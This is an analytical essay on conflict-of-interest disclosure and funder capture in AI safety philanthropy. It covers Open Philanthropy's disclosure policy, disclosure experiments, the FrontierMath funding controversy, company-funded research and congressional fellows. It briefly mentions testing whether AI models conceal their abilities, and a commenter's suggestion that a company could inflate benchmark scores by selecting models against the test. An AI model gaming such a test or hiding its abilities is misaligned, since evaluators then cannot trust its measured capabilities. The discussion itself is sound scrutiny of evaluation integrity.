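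The grant would be easier to call a success if Open Philanthropy could point to a dangerous project that Karnofsky delayed or a safety team that would not have existed without him. Directors can have such effects. OpenAI's nonprofit now has a Safety and Security Committee with the power to halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had formally requested a delay of models twice. Open Philanthropy was probably right in 2017 that oversight from inside could matter, but Karnofsky was working for Anthropic by the time the committee was using its power.

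## What funders and grantees disclose, and to whom

Outsiders can argue about the OpenAI grant because Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's ties when it announced the grant. Disclosure only helps if it reaches people who can act on it. Colleagues who approve a grant can ask for a second reviewer, read the case for it more sceptically or reject it. Another donor considering the same institute can't change the first grant, but can decide how far to trust it. The public mostly sees the resulting research, and people who know who funded it can be more careful with conclusions that suit the funder.

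Personal ties matter to other donors because a large funder's approval is evidence that a project is good, and a tie to the applicant can weaken that evidence. Suppose the funder approves 60% of the good proposals it investigates and 20% of the poor ones. If a donor thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or poor, learning that the funder approved it should raise the donor's estimate that it is good from 50% to 75%. But if friendship with the applicant raises the approval rates to 75% and 50%, the estimate should rise only to 60%. A donor who doesn't know about the friendship would still put it at 75%.

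### The 2017 change

Open Philanthropy's public descriptions of its grants used to disclose relationships between its staff and the grantee. In August 2017 it stopped publishing these disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant. Grant investigators still had to disclose such relationships to the people who approved grants. In its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy explained that its view of what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees.

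The privacy argument has some merit, because a funder that announces an investigator is dating a grantee's employee also exposes the employee, who may never have agreed to that. The funder can reduce the intrusion by leaving out names, although in a small field some readers will guess them. Another donor can learn most of what they need from a statement such as "The investigator has a close personal relationship with a senior employee, so a colleague evaluated the grant."

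The argument about useful information is weaker. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, explained why Open Philanthropy would stop writing in detail about every grant. Two posts on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours and still only outlined the reasoning. General readers sent few helpful criticisms, so the staff relied mostly on the communities that knew each subject best. Those are good reasons to write less about why a grant is promising, but they hardly apply to a single sentence disclosing a friendship, since the investigator has to tell the approvers about it anyway.

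When a funder explains little about its reasons, outsiders have to rely more on who made the decision. Open Philanthropy's public description of a $10.7 million grant in 2022 to Redwood Research, an AI safety institute, was two sentences long. Another donor could learn almost nothing from it except that Open Philanthropy had approved the grant. Removing the old disclosures also made it harder for outsiders to check whether grants that involved personal ties had turned out better or worse than others.

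In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jeff Kaufman argued that organisations should publish their conflict-of-interest policies, a more modest demand than publishing the conflicts themselves. He noted that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations already do this. Publishing a policy lets people who want to change a community's norms see what is already in place, lets other organisations borrow from it, and lets anyone worried about a particular case see which rules should have applied. In reply, Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, promised to publish its policy and later did. A reader soon checked it in the way Kaufman had in mind, asking how the wording applied to relationships inside the organisation.

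Open Philanthropy's published summary of its conflict policy addressed most of Kaufman's argument, but the 2017 change made his last reason much less useful. Outsiders could read that a close friendship might call for an independent reviewer, but they would have to know about the friendship before they could ask whether a particular grant had such a reviewer. Kaufman disclosed his own ties in a few lines at the end of his post. His wife was on GiveWell's board and worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, his employer had received money from Open Philanthropy, and he had not shown his wife the post.

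### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment that bears on whether telling approvers about a tie can only help them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators. The estimators had to guess the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that its value lay between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

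Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. The experimenters paid some advisers on the same scale for the estimator's accuracy. They paid the others for high guesses, from $1 if the estimator was 50 cents to a dollar too high, up to $5.50 if the estimator was more than $5 too high. Among estimators whose advisers were paid for high guesses, some saw a note saying so in large type just under the advice, and others saw no note. Every adviser also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

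| Average per round | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
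| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more on average, but the advice had risen by $4. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerated more partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The increases in exaggeration and error are statistically significant, but the differences in pay just miss the usual threshold.

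The average guess with disclosure in the table, $18.14, is almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice moved the average closer to the true value even though individual guesses got worse. A second experiment with 261 people avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which people could judge better. On average, advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one, and $255,000 when they had a disclosed one. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

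Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice games with different prizes. Some advisers gained only if the person picked the worse game. Of the people advised to pick that game, 52% did so when the conflict was hidden and 81% when the adviser had disclosed it. After the disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. They felt less pressure when they learned of the conflict from someone else, decided in private or had time to think.

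Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked people to guess how many dots in a large grid were filled in, with help from an adviser who knew the answer. When advisers had no choice about their conflict, disclosure backfired as before. They then let advisers choose between a payment for accuracy and a larger payment if the guess was far too high. The share of advisers who chose the conflict fell from 63% without disclosure to 33% when they would have to disclose it, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

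In a further experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest when there was no disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. The difference between the voluntary and compulsory groups was not significant. But in the voluntary group, the experimenters told people when their adviser had chosen not to disclose, so silence looked suspicious. Under Open Philanthropy's 2017 policy, silence could mean that there was no tie or that the funder had decided not to publish it.

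It is uncertain how much of this applies to grantmakers. A grant investigator earns a salary whether or not a friend gets the money, and has to work with the same approvers for years. Unlike the students, the approvers can ask questions and look for other evidence. But most investigators who favour a friend probably believe what they write, which makes their bias harder to spot than a paid exaggeration. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments most favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

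Reputation may not solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse. They also thought compulsory disclosure might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but a grant rarely has two investigators competing for the approvers' attention.

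The social pressure probably does carry over. An approver who turns down a grant just after a colleague has disclosed a friendship may seem to be accusing the colleague of favouritism. The dice experiment suggests that the legal team, not the investigator, should tell approvers about a conflict, and that approvers should decide without the investigator in the room. An independent assessment would help more, because approvers could compare it with the investigator's. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted conflicted advice properly only if they received unconflicted advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was slanted.

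Sah and Loewenstein's more hopeful result applies best to interests that people can give up, such as shares, consulting fees and board seats. Family ties can't be given up, but an investigator whose brother applies for a grant can pass the application to a colleague, and may be more inclined to do so if other people will read about the tie. This is another argument for public disclosure, and Open Philanthropy did not address it when it gave its reasons in 2017.

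### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Grantees also have to decide what to disclose about their funding. Epoch AI, the institute whose former staff later founded Mechanize, handled this badly with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. When Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time that same day, in a note added to the fifth version of its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

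Many contributors to FrontierMath still didn't know that OpenAI had funded it. A contractor for Epoch complained about this on LessWrong in January 2025, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email in case they leaked. The contractor believed that most of them thought only Epoch would hold the questions and run the test.

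OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems in the FrontierMath benchmark and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed this only after the complaint.

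Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, first said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and what access they had. Epoch later narrowed this claim, saying that the contract had never stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them and not others, so it can't blame OpenAI for the whole failure to disclose. Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable condition.

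The contributors could have made the most use of the information, and they needed it before they started work. Some had probably hoped to help the world notice dangerous progress in AI, and might have refused to write problems for a company pursuing that progress. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone would check. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI could use the benchmark to improve its models without training them on it, by testing many experimental models and keeping the changes that raised the score.

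Readers of the o3 announcement could not tell how much to trust the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed it was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had never seen. Besiroglu had written as though a set of such problems already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI would receive the questions in the 50-problem set but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this ruled out the test Glazer had promised. He had a point, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them.

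Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. But the AI researcher Gary Marcus called its presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and said that people should not take the company seriously unless it explained its arrangement with Epoch and how it had used the problems (Meyer 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*). Acknowledging the connection in November would have spared both organisations most of this criticism. It would also have let readers discount the score a little from the start, rather than learn of the connection a month later and wonder what else they didn't know.

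Epoch promised to tell future contributors about company funding and access to data before they took part, and to publish both. Its disclosures since then have been much better. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, Epoch reported the payment and the free computing credits beside the results. It added in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish whatever it found. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch owns a newer benchmark of unsolved problems and sells access to the programs that check answers. At the launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

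Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts and dates, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists work for or with companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and discloses that Epoch invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares. But it gives no amounts for the company work, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's three projects with Epoch between 2024 and 2026 supplied 1% of Epoch's income or 20%. At 20%, it would be much harder for Epoch to risk annoying OpenAI.

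Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, now also tells its readers that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested on it. Readers need the second fact, which is easy to leave out, to see why the funding matters.

A funding disclosure doesn't show whether the work is sound. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems (42%) because of errors. Knowing all about OpenAI's funding would not have made readers more likely to notice the errors, because nearly all the problems were secret.

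### Funding statements in papers

Most research on AI risk reaches the public as papers, with any funding notice near the end. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AI safety papers include one, but figures for AI research more broadly suggest that many papers don't. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of about 111,000 papers that cite AI models, found no funding section or acknowledgement in 44% of them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found funding for 61% of papers from top AI conferences, including 10% with money from large technology companies.

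Some of the remaining papers had no grant, and others were written by employees of a company that pays their salaries and is listed under their names, so it would be wrong to conclude that anyone was hiding something. But a reader can't tell these cases apart from an omission. Requiring every paper to name its funders or state that it had none would fix this with little effort, because people would notice when the statement was missing. Voluntary disclosure worked in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment for the same reason.

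Academic journals often require authors to declare conflicts of interest. But the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, had no such requirement in its code of ethics when *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined the field. The study recommends a short statement or a checkbox at submission. The statement would be better, because a ticked box would show only that a conflict exists, not what it is.

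A conference could go further and refuse papers whose authors have certain financial interests. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) considers this option but points out that peer review of companies' products also helps the public understand how they work. A ban would be especially damaging in AI safety, because company employees do a lot of the research and some of it depends on access that only the company has.

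Funding statements rarely mention personal ties, and most readers don't need them to. Someone reading a paper on deceptive AI models needs to know if the maker of one of those models paid for it. It matters much less to them whether the grant investigator and the lead author are old friends, unless the paper is about the funder. *Transformer*, a publication that covers AI and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, takes a similar approach in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025). It discloses the funding whenever it reports on or interviews a funder, and it discloses reporters' significant financial and romantic conflicts, but not their friendships. A reader of an article about Coefficient Giving might reasonably want to know about a reporter's close friendship with its staff as well.

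### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose a funder gives $900,000 to the Larch Institute, an invented organisation that tests whether AI models conceal their abilities. The grant investigator used to live with Larch's research director. An equally imaginary AI company called Norvane, whose models Larch tests, is paying another $600,000. The funder could announce that it manages conflicts under its policy, and Larch could thank its generous supporters, and nobody would learn anything. A useful public statement might read:

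> The funder gave Larch $900,000 for 2027 and 2028, which is 60% of the project's budget. The investigator who first proposed the grant shared a house with a senior member of Larch's staff until March 2026. She answered questions about Larch, and a colleague with no ties to it evaluated the project and recommended the grant. Norvane, whose models Larch tests, pays the other 40%. Norvane can see the test questions but not the answers. It has ten days to point out factual errors in a draft and cannot delay or block publication. Larch gave its contractors this information before they began work.

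Before deciding, the approvers need more detail than the public version gives. They should know who the housemate was, how close the two still are, and whether the independent evaluator had seen the investigator's opinion before forming one. Other donors can learn from the public version that someone without a tie recommended the grant, and so give the approval more weight. If Larch's staff objected to the mention of the house, "a close personal relationship" would be nearly as informative.

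Readers of Larch's results mainly need the sentences about Norvane. Those sentences need to appear in the paper and beside any published scores, because few readers will visit the funder's website. Larch would also have to keep the statement up to date, because if Norvane hired it for a second project a year later, people would still be using the results of the first.

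## Whether funders capture the field they pay for

Recusal and disclosure deal with one grant at a time. A funder could follow every rule on both for ten years and still end up with a field that mostly agrees with it. Capture is a lasting bias in an organisation or field towards the interests of those who fund it or give it access, and it can happen even if everyone is honest.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not it affects a decision, but capture is an effect and can happen without any conflict. Suppose an investigator has never met the applicants, owns no shares, and funds the proposals she finds most convincing. She has nothing to disclose and no reason to withdraw from the decision. But if she controls most of the money, researchers with other ideas will gradually leave for other work.

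A company's interests are fairly plain, since it wants to sell its products and avoid costly rules, but a philanthropic funder's are less so. The funder may want researchers to share its opinions, which is not a financial interest, and it also has a reputation, friendships and past grants to defend.

Critics of AI risk funding make three claims that are easy to confuse, though someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. They argue that one dominant funder narrows what risk researchers study and say, that AI companies bias the research they support, and that funders of risk research have too much influence over government.

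### How a field can tilt when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a field has 200 researchers. Half think the best way to reduce AI risk is testing models before release, and half think it is campaigning for slower development. The main funder prefers testing. In each round of grants, the testing group grows by 20% because it can hire, and the campaigning group shrinks by 20% because some of its members can't find jobs.

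| Round | Testing group | Campaigning group | Share of the field that favours testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 2 | 144 | 64 | 69% |
| 3 | 173 | 51 | 77% |

An outsider who surveyed the field after three rounds would find that 77% of the experts favoured testing, and might take that as evidence for it, even though nobody in the example has changed their mind or learned anything about AI. A weaker preference would produce a similar majority more slowly. If the groups grew and shrank by 5% a round, 73% of the field would favour testing after ten rounds.

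The table doesn't show whether the funder in the example chose well, because it would look the same whether testing was better or worse. If testing is better, the grants served their purpose by moving people to more useful work.

*Experimentation by industrial selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a formal model and the history of medicine to argue that company money can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual. This requires only that scientists use a range of methods and that success brings them further success. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) retells one of their cases, a class of heart drugs. Company-funded studies that measured irregular heartbeats found that the drugs worked very well, but later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing people. The scientists who ran the company-funded studies could have been entirely sincere.

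Funders can shape a field by choosing which research to support, even when that research is correct. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Cigarette makers benefited because his work drew attention to another cause of the disease.

Medicine also has the best figures on the association between sponsorship and results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled studies that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of other studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality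 and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method, and they reported satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment) more often than the other studies. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The ratios don't apply to AI risk research, where few papers test a product against a clear outcome. The findings are still a reason to doubt that a funder or reader could detect bias in AI research by checking whether each paper is well done.

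### Coefficient Giving and its critics

In 2021, Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the most influential way of studying risks to humanity's survival. Cremer described getting it published in *Democratising Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Cremer wrote that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. They worried in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism would cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She said that she and Kemp did not know whether the concern was warranted.

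Several funders replied below the post. One promised that such criticism would not count against the pair or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had warned the pair "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said the fund wanted to pay for critiques of popular ideas. Another commenter blamed much of the hostility on the paper, which he thought made too many assertions with too little argument.

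Cremer's post describes frightened colleagues but no threats from a funder. It is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy punished critics, and better evidence that some senior people expected it to. That expectation alone can narrow a field, because a scholar who depends on one funder has little reason to test whether the fear is justified. Friendly replies are slightly reassuring, but a record of renewing critics' grants would be more convincing.

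Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, showed more clearly what one donor can do. In June 2024 it announced that it would leave several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and would not enter new ones by default. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures declined to fund that work. It also stopped funding work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates. Habryka said that his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had also lost access to Good Ventures' money.

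Moskovitz explained his reasons in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. He felt responsible for grantees he had no time to know, and each area took energy and attention as well as money. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust grantees by default, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. Habryka objected that the policy amounted to "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions", and that the subject was too complicated for a donor to decide in advance what people may conclude. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's impression of Open Philanthropy's staff, that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

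This is good evidence that one couple's preferences can close off a subject that their own advisers want to study. Whether it was capture depends partly on how long the effect lasts. In October 2025, about 16 months after ruling out work on digital minds, Good Ventures became open to funding it again, and to considering a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy case by case. Commenters had argued for months about whether Open Philanthropy avoided the American right. Some cited past grants, including one to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union, as evidence that it did not. The 2025 announcement suggests that there had been limits on funding right-of-centre work, at least in AI policy.

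Other donors replaced some of the money. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a shrimp welfare charity reported that Open Philanthropy had supplied 80–90% of its funding and that another donor, the Navigation Fund, would cover the gap until the end of 2026. Rethink Priorities, a research institute, believed it had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience and had found no long-term replacement. Researchers who left that subject in 2024 may not have returned when the original donor resumed funding it.

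Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has made a more serious accusation. She wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause in AI development, and that she had since concluded it lied to her because it served Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and Karnofsky's marriage to its president make her suspicion understandable. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser also sat on Anthropic's board, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropic work, and Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

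Elmore's post gives no evidence of the motive beyond her own inference, and Karnofsky's earlier views offer a simpler explanation. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, he was already arguing that alarmist publicity and early regulation would do harm. A funder with that history could have turned down a pause campaign in 2023 without considering Anthropic.

One commenter told Elmore that people honestly disagree about how the public would receive such a campaign, how much safety work is possible inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. She answered that most objections came down to a fear of losing reputation and access in the industry. If she is right, companies have influenced what funders support, even if nobody lied to her. Another commenter, in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, thought Politico often covered effective altruism in bad faith but still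 called this dynamic unhealthy. Protecting access to the companies could still be the right choice for a funder if that access does more good than the campaign would.

PauseAI US has found money elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000, nearly half of the $440,000 yearly budget Elmore had projected for the group. So Coefficient Giving can't keep a view out of the field by refusing to fund it. It can still affect how large each side becomes, because it has far more money to give than anyone else.

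Some grantees report criticism of Coefficient Giving. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* repeated Elmore's accusation and disclosed Transformer's own funding. This is evidence against the idea that grantees are afraid to mention such criticism, though reporting someone else's accusation is safer than making one.

### Research that AI companies do and pay for

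Frontier AI companies publish a lot of safety research, but on a rather narrow range of topics. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and by the end of the period only the universities were studying ethics and bias. About 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in products already in use, such as persuasion, medical advice and copyright.

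Companies have a reason to avoid publishing about harm from their own products, but commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because the universities' figure was only 6%. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies hold the records of how people use their models, and that outside researchers can rarely see those records. This lack of data could keep the universities' figure low even if academics wanted to study these problems, in which case the companies would be shaping academic research without paying for it.

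These figures cover papers that companies helped to write, not research they paid others to do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* looks at funding directly. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with money from large technology companies rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This may be because companies pick better researchers or give them more computing power. Either way, students and later funders will see more of the work that companies chose to fund.

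Wider definitions of conflict of interest produce higher counts. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* found an industry conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but does not treat that as a problem in itself. A count of ties can't show bias in what gets studied unless someone also compares the topics chosen by researchers with and without ties.

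Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied a neighbouring field in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through employment, funding or collaboration. About half of the papers had such a tie, although only 21% of the authors did. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave.

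This is roughly the pattern we would expect if companies preferred to fund research on their users' mistakes over research on their own designs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to have proved that companies select research this way. Scholars who distrust the platforms may both study platform design and refuse the platforms' money, which would produce the same pattern. The study also covers only social media research, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI risk research.

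Company money has advantages for the researchers who take it. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier research finding that academics with industry funding published more and felt able to study newer and more interesting questions. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about the neutrality of company research but also wanted the companies' data and skilled staff. An academic who refused all contact with the companies would be more independent but often know less about current models.

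Some company money also comes without conditions, which protects the recipient from pressure over a particular result. But a company can still fund scientists whose views already suit it and then leave them alone, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Who picks the recipients matters more than whether the money has conditions, so OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is less worrying in this respect than a gift to researchers it chose itself.

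### Fellows in Congress

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create. Nearly $3 million had gone to the first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

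The funder also supported organizations that Congress turns to for advice. It gave $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In spring 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, a think tank led by Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. That September, Matheny joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

In April 2023, the same month as one of the RAND grants, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed several people a plan to require licences for advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final and said its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

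Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that worry about extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. She also thought licensing would protect the largest companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from competition. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most powerful models would mainly burden the companies that build them and so help smaller rivals. Many experts disagreed with him. The leaders of the two companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it that June.

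Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue policy goals, test applicants' beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Even without screening, people who worry about such risks are probably more likely to apply. The Senate offices that replied said, as one would expect, that senators made their own decisions and senior staff supervised the fellows.

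Politico's reporting is much stronger evidence of access than of undue influence. Showing undue influence would require finding a decision that an office would have made differently if it had received equally good advice from people with other funders. Mitt Romney, then a senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others had added to his fear of AI, but this was persuasion at a public hearing, where other witnesses could disagree and reporters could look up who paid RAND.

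Influence inside a congressional office is harder for outsiders to counter. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, wanted to bar fellows from working on issues in which their funder had specific policy interests. Stretton's rule would remove the conflict, but it would also keep many fellows away from the subjects they know best. Both sides agreed that Congress has too few people who understand the technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped that permanent staff would one day make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary. Paying those staff with public money would reduce the dependence on outside funders more than any rule for fellows.

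### Telling capture from agreement

Agreement between funders and grantees is not necessarily evidence of capture. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted MIRI's approach, and their doubts held up because deep learning succeeded. It would be a mistake to count that as a tilt towards the funder's interests.

One way to tell the difference is to survey the same researchers again, including those who have left the field. In the example of testing and campaigning, the original 200 researchers would still be evenly divided. If new evidence had persuaded the field, many of the original campaigners would have changed their minds and could say why. Surveys of AI risk researchers can't show this if they only include people who still have jobs in the field.

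Comparing signed and anonymous opinions is also useful. Researchers who honestly agree with their funder should say much the same in both. If far more researchers criticise the funder's priorities anonymously than under their own names, fear is holding some of them back. Cremer reported that several people had privately thanked her for a paper they would not have dared to write, which suggests a gap between public and private opinion but doesn't show its size.

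Funders could also ask outside judges to assess a mix of funded and rejected proposals without knowing which were which. If the judges rated rejected proposals for pause campaigns as highly as funded proposals for model testing, that would suggest that the funder was choosing proposals more for their conclusions than for their quality. The judges would need to come from outside the group the funder had already selected. Funders could also check whether grantees who publish unwelcome results lose their funding at renewal more often than equally productive colleagues. If they do, the funder is teaching other grantees to be careful about publishing such results. Only the funders have most of these records, and none appears to have published such a comparison.

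### What would make capture less likely

A second funder can slow selection considerably if it makes different choices from the first. If it kept the campaigning group at 100 people while the testing group grew as before, testing would have 63% of the field after three rounds instead of 77%. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described a major change of direction for Open Philanthropy, which was starting to work more with donors other than Good Ventures. That should make a sudden exit by one donor less damaging, but it does much less to vary the judgement behind the grants if the new donors rely on the same staff.

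Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can strengthen the bias from company funding unless it comes with further restrictions. This could happen if an independent funder rewards long publication lists, because company money has already helped some researchers to produce them. A new funder that wants to widen AI risk research would have to consider people with few publications, including some who have few because their work is poor.

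It is also unclear how much a dominant funder should pay to create competitors. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, another programme meant to bring in more donors. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if it had, and that he too wanted more funders. But another commenter pointed out that Tallinn could pay for such programmes himself, and that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy would not be very independent of it.

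Governments can add money that doesn't depend on a few rich people. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an organisation to watch for signs that people are losing control of AI, with a budget of about $50 million for its first two or three years. Most of this would come from philanthropists independent of the frontier AI companies, with support from governments as well. Philanthropists can withdraw faster than elections change governments, and most of those who fund AI safety are in the United States. But a government has its own interests and may not welcome research that criticises its policies.

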